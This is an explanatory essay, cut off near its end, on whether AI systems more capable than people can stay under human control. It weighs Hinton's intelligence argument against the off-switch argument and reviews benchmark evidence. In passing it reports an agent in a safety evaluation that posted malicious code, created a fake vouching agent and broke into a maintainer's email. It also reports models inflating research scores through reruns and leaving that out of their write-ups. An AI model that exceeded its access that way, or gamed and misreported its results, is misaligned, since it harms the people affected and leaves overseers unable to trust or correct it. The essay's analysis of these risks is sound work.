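# Whether AI Systems Smarter Than Most People Can Be Controlled in Practice

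## The argument from greater intelligence to loss of control

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do better than most people at many kinds of mental work, such as writing software, translating and answering exam questions. Companies and governments use them every day, and the systems mostly do what their users ask. They run on computers that people own, and act beyond those computers through accounts and permissions that people grant. Some researchers think this arrangement cannot last as the systems improve, because people cannot control something more intelligent than themselves for long. Others think this worry is confused, because a program has no body and its owners can switch it off. Both views are usually stated in a sentence or two, which is too brief to give a complete argument.

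### Basic terms

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. By itself, it only takes in text, images or sound and produces an output, usually text. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call on, such as a search engine or a function that sends an email. The model writes a request in an agreed format, a surrounding program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as further input. An agent is a model that someone has set up to take a series of such actions in pursuit of a task, rather than only to answer questions. A model's requests therefore take effect only through the surrounding program, and somebody decided which requests that program will carry out.

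A wholesaler might let an AI agent handle its email and payments. The agent reads incoming invoices, checks them against orders, writes to suppliers, and pays bills of up to $5,000 through a connection to the company's bank.

The agent's capability is how well it performs a given kind of task when it has the chance. Capability is always relative to the task: this agent might match invoices to orders better than any bookkeeper and still be poor at telling when a supplier is lying. Its access is the set of actions it can carry out with the tools, permissions and equipment it has, which here means a mailbox and payments below the limit. Capability and access come apart easily. A crude script with the bank password has more access than a brilliant model that can only read the mail. (Some writers speak of an AI's "control" over a mailbox or a machine. "Access" is the better word, because it keeps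 "control" free for what people have over the AI.)

Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one aims for, including against opposition. The part about opposition matters most. An agent that pays a supplier because the finance director wants it to has shown capability and access, but hardly any power of its own. It would show power if it made the payment even though the director tried to block it.

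Control is people's ability to notice, stop, undo and redirect what an AI system does, and they can have some of these abilities without the others. If a company's AI agent pays a forged invoice on a Friday night and nobody checks until Monday, the company can still switch the agent off, but whether it gets the money back depends on the bank.

Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims match what its developers and users intend, and it differs from control. A well-aligned agent might run unsupervised for years without ever working against the company, though it could still make expensive mistakes, while a badly aligned one might do no damage because a clerk approves every payment.

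### Four things "smarter" can mean

The meaning of "AI is smarter than us" depends on who "us" refers to. On the weakest reading, it means that a system does better than most people. Many systems do this on many tasks, but the standard is low, because people employed to do a task, such as bookkeepers, are usually better at it than most people.

Doing better than the best individual is a much stronger claim. It would mean that no living accountant could reconcile the wholesaler's books as accurately as the agent. Such a system could still be less capable than an organisation. A large audit firm has lawyers, decades of records, and hundreds of specialists it can assign to one client. No single auditor can match the firm, so a system that outperforms every individual auditor might not match it either. To outperform the best organisation, a system would have to do better than an entire audit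 firm, bank fraud department or national intelligence agency at that organisation's own work.

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all areas of thought. The definition requires breadth as well as a high level of ability, so superintelligence is not simply the highest of the other levels. A system that outperformed every organisation in the world at one narrow job but was useless at the rest would not qualify.

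Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using evidence about one level of capability to support claims about another. For example, a high score on a medical exam shows that a system answers exam questions better than most people, and perhaps most doctors, but not that it could outmanoeuvre a hospital.

### The argument from intelligence

In its short form the argument for losing control runs:

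1. AI systems exceed people in intelligence, or soon will.
2. The less intelligent cannot reliably control the more intelligent.
3. So people will lose control of AI systems.

The claim that AI exceeds people is easiest to defend if it means "most people, at many tasks", but the claim that the less intelligent cannot keep control is most believable when the more intelligent party is a superintelligence. Read this way, the two claims don't support the conclusion, because a system can exceed most people at many tasks without being a superintelligence. The conclusion may follow later if the systems keep improving, but the argument then rests on a forecast rather than on what anyone can observe today.

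The best-known defender of the claim about control is Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind present models. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that there are "not many examples in nature" of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He said that human supervision of a far more intelligent system is "rather like asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult", except that the difference could be much greater.

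The shortage of examples of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one may mean that such control is hard, or only that the situation is rare. There is no case in nature in which the less intelligent party built the more intelligent one, chose its training and owned the machinery it runs on. The phrase "in nature" also excludes states and firms, through which people of ordinary ability direct more gifted people, and critics of the argument cite these as counterexamples.

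According to Zhao (2025), who interviewed him at a conference, Hinton sees only one example of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, which is a baby controlling its mother. But a baby cannot stop or undo anything its mother does. It is safe because she cares about it, which in the terms above is alignment and hardly control. Hinton draws the same lesson. At a hearing in Ottawa in February 2026, he recommended that developers build maternal instincts into AI, if anyone can figure out how (Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). His full position is therefore that people lose control of a more intelligent system unless it cares about them.

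The adult in the comparison with the five-year-old also has advantages other than intelligence, being tough and presumably free to move around the house. If the adult were behind a locked door and the child had the only key, the outcome would be less obvious. The adult might well talk the child into opening the door, but that would depend on how long they could talk and whether other adults had told the child what to expect.

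The argument from greater intelligence supports the claim about control better than counting cases does, because it at least gives a mechanism. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzes arguments about AI risk made by guests on a long-running podcast, and reconstructs this one as a chain of causes. AI surpasses human intelligence, a vastly more intelligent being can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and people therefore cannot control it, bargain with it or contest what it does. In the wholesaler's office, for example, such an agent would know which clerk approves invoices without reading them, and at what time of day.

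Hinton claims less than the short argument concludes. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he told the Canadian senators. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports him saying that AI gets harder to control as it gets smarter, which is easier to defend than the claim that control is impossible. His published odds vary, and they are for human extinction, a narrower event than loss of control. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) puts them at 10% to 20% over the coming decades, while the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, an interview by Alpañés (2026), quotes him at 1%.

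Jensen Huang, then the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the higher figure in September 2026 as "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. According to Constantin, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody boards a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang has a point about Hinton's record, since Hinton admitted to the senators that a prediction he made in 2016 about AI and jobs in radiology had not come true. But a poor record at forecasting what AI will do, and when, counts mainly against the claim that AI will soon surpass people, and does not weaken the claim about control.

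### The argument from the off switch

The opposite argument is just as short:

1. An AI system has no body and runs on machines that people own.
2. People can switch off the machines they own.
3. Whatever people can switch off is under their control.
4. So AI systems are under people's control.

The weak step is the claim that an off switch amounts to control. The switch only stops the agent, while control also includes noticing what it is doing, undoing it and redirecting it. The wholesaler's director can disconnect the agent at any moment, but on that Friday night she did not know there was a reason to, and by Monday the money had gone. If the agent has dealt with every supplier for two years and the staff who did that work have left, disconnecting it also stops the company's trade. The agent did not need a body to move the money, because the bank did that on its instruction.

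### The missing premise about means

Each of these arguments leaves out a premise about the AI system's means. The argument from greater intelligence to loss of control works only if the system has the means to prevail against people who try to stop it, or is intelligent enough to obtain those means. The argument that an off switch ensures safety works only if the system cannot do serious harm before somebody reaches the switch, and cannot keep them from reaching it.

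Granting the premise, the two sides disagree about how far a system can use its capability to gain access. Suppose the wholesaler's agent is extremely capable but has only its mailbox and its $5,000 limit. If its access stays as the company set it, extra capability does little more than make the agent better at paying bills. But the agent might use its mailbox to send the director a persuasive case for a higher limit, or to write to the bank in the director's name. How much access it could gain this way depends on its skill and on whether the bank telephones to check.

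At the Toronto lectures, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described a recent case in which a system took steps of this kind during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. In Field's account, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and it broke into the maintainer's email. The agent did not need a body, but it did need the ability to post on a public site and a maintainer whose email it could get into. The case is evidence against the idea that a system keeps to the access its operators meant it to have, though it does not show that an agent could do the same to a well-guarded bank.

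With the gaps filled, the argument for losing control is longer and easier to test:

1. At the tasks that decide a contest over control, the system outperforms the people and organisations that oversee it.
2. It has the means to act against them, or can obtain those means.
3. It does act against them.
4. They fail to notice, stop or undo what it does in time.
5. So they lose control of it.

### Wanting power and being able to get it

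The premise that the system does act against its overseers is about its aims, and is separate from the premises about its capability and means. Hinton makes the same distinction. In an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he said that a superintelligent AI would have many ways to get rid of people "if it wanted to". At the Toronto lectures he called being intelligent and wanting what people want "two very different things". "Wanting" here need not involve feelings, only behaviour that steers towards some result.

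Hinton says an AI may adopt control as a subgoal, a step towards whatever goal people gave it. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A very intelligent one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live better, and so probably didn't want to be removed. Greater intelligence therefore helps a system understand what people meant, but Hinton worries that it could understand this without caring about it, and that a much smarter system would often take control anyway "because that's the way to get stuff done".

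The wholesaler's agent has the task of paying suppliers on time. If the director lowers its payment limit, the agent's alignment determines whether it tries to get around the new limit, and its power determines whether it would succeed. Evidence that it would try is little evidence that it could succeed, and the reverse is also true. People can also lose control of a system that isn't trying to evade their control. For example, an agent that misreads a currency and overpays a thousand suppliers overnight is out of control during those hours.

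### How often people make the argument

Koçak and colleagues offer some evidence of how common the short arguments are. They used language models to extract chains of reasoning from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation. The material contains 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 are pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models then grouped chains that rely on the same causal story, among them these:

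| Argument | Side | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with misaligned goals eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| Self-improving AI escapes human control | Pessimistic | 10 | 10 |
| The intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable | Pessimistic | 6 | 4 |
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimistic | 10 | 10 |
| AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
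| People can oversee AI and unplug it | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| Control, not intelligence, determines the risk | Optimistic | 3 | 3 |

These numbers are small and come from one podcast, whose guests don't represent the field. Still, even among pessimists, only a minority argue from the intelligence gap alone. They more often add a premise about goals or self-improvement, so refuting the argument from the gap alone would leave most of their case intact. The unplugging argument is even rarer, and optimists more often deny that superintelligence is near.

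In this material, the arguments for 76% of the conclusions about AI's risks and impacts had at least one unstated premise, and speakers left out about a third of their causal premises. A missing premise about means fits this pattern. On existential risk, opposing speakers disagreed mainly about causes (40% of the root disagreements) and forecasts (26%), and less about present facts (19%) or values (11%). Koçak and colleagues compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, and found that both consider human extinction unacceptable. The two men disagree about whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

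## How present models compare with the most capable people

The longer argument that people would lose control of AI assumes that an AI system outperforms its overseers at the tasks that decide a contest between them. Nobody has tested that assumption as a whole. Researchers have compared models with people on one kind of task at a time, and those people have ranged from paid online participants to the best mathematicians alive. Models outperform people by the widest margin in mathematics.

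### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the easiest version, in which the number of primes up to n never differs by much more than the square root of n from the number expected if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Up to one million, for example, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is 129, well below the square root of one million, which is 1,000.

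The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs over it. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs. Alpöge published no version for people to read. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that his written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

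OpenAI produced a similar result that autumn, disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated 4 December. The conjecture held that any space that can be stretched and bent into the four-dimensional sphere without tearing can also be turned into it smoothly, without creases. OpenAI's model found a space that can be stretched and bent into the sphere, but not without a crease. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof for one such space, but OpenAI also states in the papers that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

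A month earlier, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model that is not on sale to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result implies that a quantum computer usually cannot answer a yes-or-no question about random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Savings on that scale require structured data, as Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

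On the Riemann hypothesis, AI is being compared with every mathematician who tried to prove it in 167 years, which is about as hard a comparison as there could be. The proof also came sooner than well-placed people expected. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the leading mathematicians alive, had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The forecast was not necessarily a bad one, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen.

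But a model did not beat the mathematicians on its own. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by his own account, Alpöge chose the direction of the work and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. Alpöge started in an easier area of mathematics, then moved to one that seemed to let him combine two ideas. Together they did what no expert had done alone. Such guidance is not always necessary. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

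The models also build on earlier human work. Kim Morrison, a former research mathematician, helped develop the methods behind one of OpenAI's two proofs about four-dimensional spheres. Morrison is mostly delighted, but regrets that Lean has so far checked only the other proof (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*).

In some cases the models' advantage may be that they solve problems sooner, more than that they solve problems people can't. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who posed the conjecture about quantum computers with Andris Ambainis in 2009, thinks people would very likely have proved it given some more years. Physical Superintelligence's system found its proof on the third day of a run. There is less evidence about whether people would have proved the Riemann hypothesis on their own. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague of the mathematician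 Alessandro Masullo posted Masullo's 940-page draft of a proof, written without AI. Within hours several readers using AI models reported problems in it, and Masullo regards it as unfinished.

A list of solved problems also leaves out the ones that the models tried and failed to solve. If a company runs its model on thousands of open problems and publishes only the successes, these may just be the problems that suit a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI threatens human survival, answers that such selection cannot explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because people had for decades named that proof as the result to watch for (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). This is a good answer for that problem, but it doesn't show how often the models fail on the rest.

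Another objection is that these results are not proofs at all. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. This is a serious point about what mathematics is for, but it is weaker as an argument about ability, because the truth of the Riemann hypothesis is now settled and people had not been able to settle it. The objection also doesn't apply to every case. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that human experts have already understood the proof of his conjecture and written a readable account of it.

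### Research judgement

Mathematics is unusual in that a computer can tell a correct proof from an incorrect one. Developers use this when they train models by reinforcement learning, a method that has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to success. The method needs a quick and definite signal of success. Choosing a promising research direction gives no such signal, so models are likely to be weaker at it.

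Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked two models to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their work with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet connection.

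OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably, and adjusting for time lowered the figure to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would raise their scores, and their records show they recognised that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them.

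Two newer models still failed to solve the task fully, even though they had probably seen the human paper during training. So carrying out the idea was difficult, as well as having it.

The test compares the models with a successful piece of expert research, which is a higher standard than a typical researcher's work. Most research projects don't lead to a publishable technique, and a human team given the same 3,000 hours and told to invent something might also have produced little. The test covers only one invention, and it is good evidence that these two models could not match a strong human result on demand, but weaker evidence that they were worse than the average AI researcher.

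Choosing between other people's ideas is a purer test of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would average 50%, with a standard error of about five points for 92 pairs, so the model's score is less than two standard errors above chance, while the human estimate is more than five. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, even though models had become better at mathematics since the original test.

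METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a similar pattern in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The human comparison for the designs is a small group of specialists judging work in their own field. They may have demanding tastes, but taste alone can't easily explain why they found no useful designs at all. METR (2026) also examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable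 answers. METR still thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

Models contribute more when a person supplies some of the judgement. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. The experiment compared two kinds of human-AI team and did not test people or models working alone. It bears on the premise because the overseers of an AI system can use AI too. For example, the wholesaler's director would be harder to deceive if she had a good model checking the payments for her.

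### Long software tasks

An agent that works against its overseers would need to carry through long pieces of work without help. The best-known measure of this ability is METR's time horizon. METR takes a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time. (The length is the expert's working time. The model may finish much sooner.)

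The horizon has grown quickly. In January 2026, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours. Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts had been much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test set contained few very long tasks and the model could do nearly all of the others. METR has since added much longer tasks, and according to the November update, some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

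The human comparison is with one expert working alone, and the model only has to succeed half of the time. Few employers would accept that. How much the horizon shrinks under a stricter standard depends on how failures are spread, but a simple assumption gives an idea. Suppose that the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of the task. With a 50% horizon of h hours, the chance of completing a task of t hours is then

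(1/2)^(t/h).

With h at 12 hours, the formula gives a success rate of 80% on tasks that take an expert about 3.9 hours, and 99% on tasks that take about ten minutes. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, and Opus 4.6 is no longer among the best, but the gap between 12 hours and ten minutes shows how much information about reliability a single horizon figure can leave out.

Benchmark tasks may also overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. He finds that at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Work inside a company is messier than benchmark tasks, which usually have clear instructions and a definite end.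 However, Naam doesn't compare the companies' data with METR's direct measurements, so part of the difference may come from the extrapolation.

### Persuasion, negotiation and forecasting

In a dispute over control, skill at dealing with people could matter more than skill with software. The wholesaler's agent, for example, would have to persuade the director to agree to a higher limit, and being able to predict the bank's reaction would help.

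Models could already be more persuasive than ordinary people in 2025. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants briefly debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 online. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and political leaning. When the human and AI opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without them, it was about as persuasive as people.

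People who debate strangers online for a small fee may not try very hard, so the experiment in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) paid its human persuaders for success. In an online quiz with 1,242 participants, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer quiz takers towards a right or wrong answer. The quiz takers followed the model about 7.6 percentage points more often than the human persuaders. Both experiments used models now well out of date, so they probably understate what present models can do. Neither used professional salespeople or fraudsters as persuaders, and a quiz taker with little to lose is easier to persuade than a bank clerk whose job depends on refusing.

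The clearest contest between AI and people in negotiation dates from 2022 and used the board game Diplomacy. Seven players make private agreements and then all move at once, so each must persuade others and guess who will break a promise. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Meta's Diplomacy team, 2022) describes a system named Cicero that played anonymously in 40 online games. Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its opponents were regular players, not champions, and it had a planning component built for this one game, so the result is weak evidence of how a general model would do in a negotiation whose rules and stakes keep changing.

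In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models and superforecasters, who are among the best human forecasters, estimate the probabilities of future events. Their forecasts are graded by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the institute's October 2025 update, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. The institute projected at the time that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. Because the lead was narrow and GPT-4.5 was released in early 2025, the result is no reason to think that superforecasters are still ahead.

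### Best performance and consistent performance

For some tasks, a system needs to succeed only once. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof in each independent attempt, it has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and the proof checker Lean can reject the failed ones. But a wholesaler that uses a system to pay invoices needs every payment to be right. Mathematical results therefore measure how good a system's best work is, while anyone who relies on a system also needs to know how reliable it is, meaning how consistently it succeeds across repeated attempts and small changes to a task.

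*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) measured models' accuracy on a single try separately from their consistency. It compares models with ordinary people, who would find its 544 questions easy. The questions were built from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Because the questions were based on known failures of models, the scores are not error rates for everyday work.

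Small error rates matter most when a task has many steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, an agent completes 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so about 95% of the time, though the improvement per step is less than two percentage points and would hardly show on a benchmark.

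This calculation assumes that nobody corrects anything. Suppose instead that a check catches a share c of the failed steps, and that the agent gets one new attempt at each of them. The chance of success per step rises to p + (1 − p) × c × p. For a task of 50 steps this gives:

| Success per step | No checking | Half of failures caught | All failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 60% | 98% |
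| 99% | 61% | 78% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With a perfect check, an agent that gets 98% of steps right does better than an unchecked agent that gets 99.9% right. If the check misses half of the failures, more attempts hardly help. Even with unlimited retries, the 98% agent finishes the task correctly only about 60% of the time, because the missed mistakes remain in the work. This helps explain why models do so well in programming and mathematics, where software finds many of the mistakes.

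Retrying also fails when the mistakes are not independent. An agent that has misunderstood what the director means by "overdue" will misunderstand it again on the second attempt. Some steps, such as a payment to a forger, cannot be retried. Retrying also requires a trustworthy check, and Epoch AI's experiment gives reason to doubt a model's reports on its own work. Retrying is harder for an agent that acts against its overseers, because a failed step may alert them before it can try again.

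A human bookkeeper who gets 98% of steps right would also finish only about a third of 50-step tasks without a mistake. Firms cope by having a second person check the books and by keeping records that let them find and reverse errors. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI system and an organisation, including the checks each uses.

### What "smarter than most people" can mean

"Smarter than most people" is true of present models if it means that a good model does better than a randomly chosen adult on many tasks, most of them done on a screen with fairly clear instructions. The skills involved go beyond those tested in exams. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models and crowdsourced participants to describe an alien creature, and scored how far each description departed from the features of familiar animals. The participants scored lower than the worst model. This result goes against the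 common view that ordinary people can invent things while models can only recombine what exists, although the judges were AI models and a stranger creature is not necessarily a better idea.

Calling a model "smarter than most people" does not mean that it has more of a single thing called intelligence, since the same models that come up with stranger creatures than people do still fail some questions that almost anyone could answer. How models compare with the most capable people depends on the skill. Models, sometimes with an expert's guidance, have surpassed the best individuals at finding proofs, but they remain behind specialists at judging and designing research. There is little evidence comparing models with whole organisations, and it does not favour the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own real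 work tasks, and none of them met the standard it sets for its employees.

The two models in Hong's title also lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. A single score can't show how uneven a model's abilities are. These models fell short at office work, which a reader who knew only the index might not expect. Judging them by office work alone could also mislead, because it would leave the reader unprepared for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. GPT-6.2 Astra is near the top of the index but below chance on *TASTE*.

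Yudkowsky and Williams disagree about how long this unevenness will last. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to anything that can be definitively tested, including making AI better at making AI. Williams thinks such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Their views partly agree, since nobody can check a wedding plan as Lean checks a proof, but they differ over how many tasks are similarly hard to test.

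The same division applies to the tasks that might decide a contest over control. An agent trying to break into a computer finds out within seconds whether it has succeeded and can practise on thousands of copies, while one trying to keep a finance director's trust for two years gets little feedback and may get only one attempt. Models therefore seem much more likely to soon outperform the best people at breaking into computers than at keeping someone's trust for years.

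## Whether intelligence brings power

A model could outperform the best people at breaking into computers, and even at keeping people's trust, and still not prevail against them. Whether greater intelligence brings power depends partly on what "intelligence" means. When the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gave a common definition, the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, someone asked him whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, accepts the criticism and adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

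### Two meanings of "intelligence"

If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, it brings power by definition, so calling a superintelligence powerful adds no information. If it means skill at abstract reasoning, its link to power is an empirical question, and the link could be weak. Arguments go wrong when they switch from one meaning to the other. For example, if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, someone might correctly say that AI was becoming more intelligent, in the sense of better at abstract reasoning, and then conclude without further evidence that it was getting better at achieving goals against opposition.

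The definition in terms of goals is more sensible than the Stalin example makes it look. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. Stalin succeeded in one environment, where he had a secret police. In a wholesaler's accounts department he might have been unremarkable. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a formula in 2007:

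Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent, V(π, μ) is how well it can expect to do in environment μ, and the sum runs over all the environments. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Every agent faces the same environments, so none gets credit for resources it already has, such as an army. But because the score averages over many starting positions, it doesn't measure how an agent would do from one particular position, such as having a mailbox with a $5,000 payment limit.

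Barack and Jaegle (2022) go further in *Extended Intelligence*, arguing that the ability to perform tasks successfully belongs to an agent together with its context, including other people and technology, because an agent's performance usually changes when its context does. This seems too strong for mathematics, since a model that proves theorems in one data centre will prove them in another. The claim fits better where success depends on other people's cooperation. For example, to judge whether the wholesaler's agent is clever enough to empty the company's account, we would have to know what the bank will accept from the agent.

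The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to avoid the word "intelligence". In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call intelligence a slippery concept and split it into capability and power. On this view, a system can become more capable without gaining power that people haven't given it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. The phrase "should be" makes this partly a recommendation, and a company can ignore it, for example by giving an AI agent the password to its bank account.

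### Authority and trust

Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you, and much less from brilliant scheming. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel thinks games like Diplomacy and Go mislead people about this because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but he doesn't think training AI to be very good at tasks like coding does much to produce them.

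Patel's argument explains where Trump's power comes from now, but not how he got it. Trump first had to win elections, which some people do better than others, so political skill is a capability too. Patel convincingly warns that skill at physics or coding is different from skill at politics, but the argument that no kind of capability brings much power is weaker.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees with Patel that the most powerful people are not the smartest, but points out that they hire physicists. Intelligence is then necessary for power but not sufficient, and an AI could hire people and other AIs in the same way. But the example also supports Patel's point. The physicists work for the president because he has the authority and the budget. To hire physicists, an AI would need money and a way to pay them.

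### The test scores of executives and politicians

Sweden is a good place to study how much intelligence helps people reach powerful positions, because its military used to test nearly every man at 18. For *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the scores of 1.3 million men with the jobs they held between 2004 and 2010, including 26,000 men who ran a company at some point in that period. The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed each conscript and rated traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, which Adams and colleagues call noncognitive ability.

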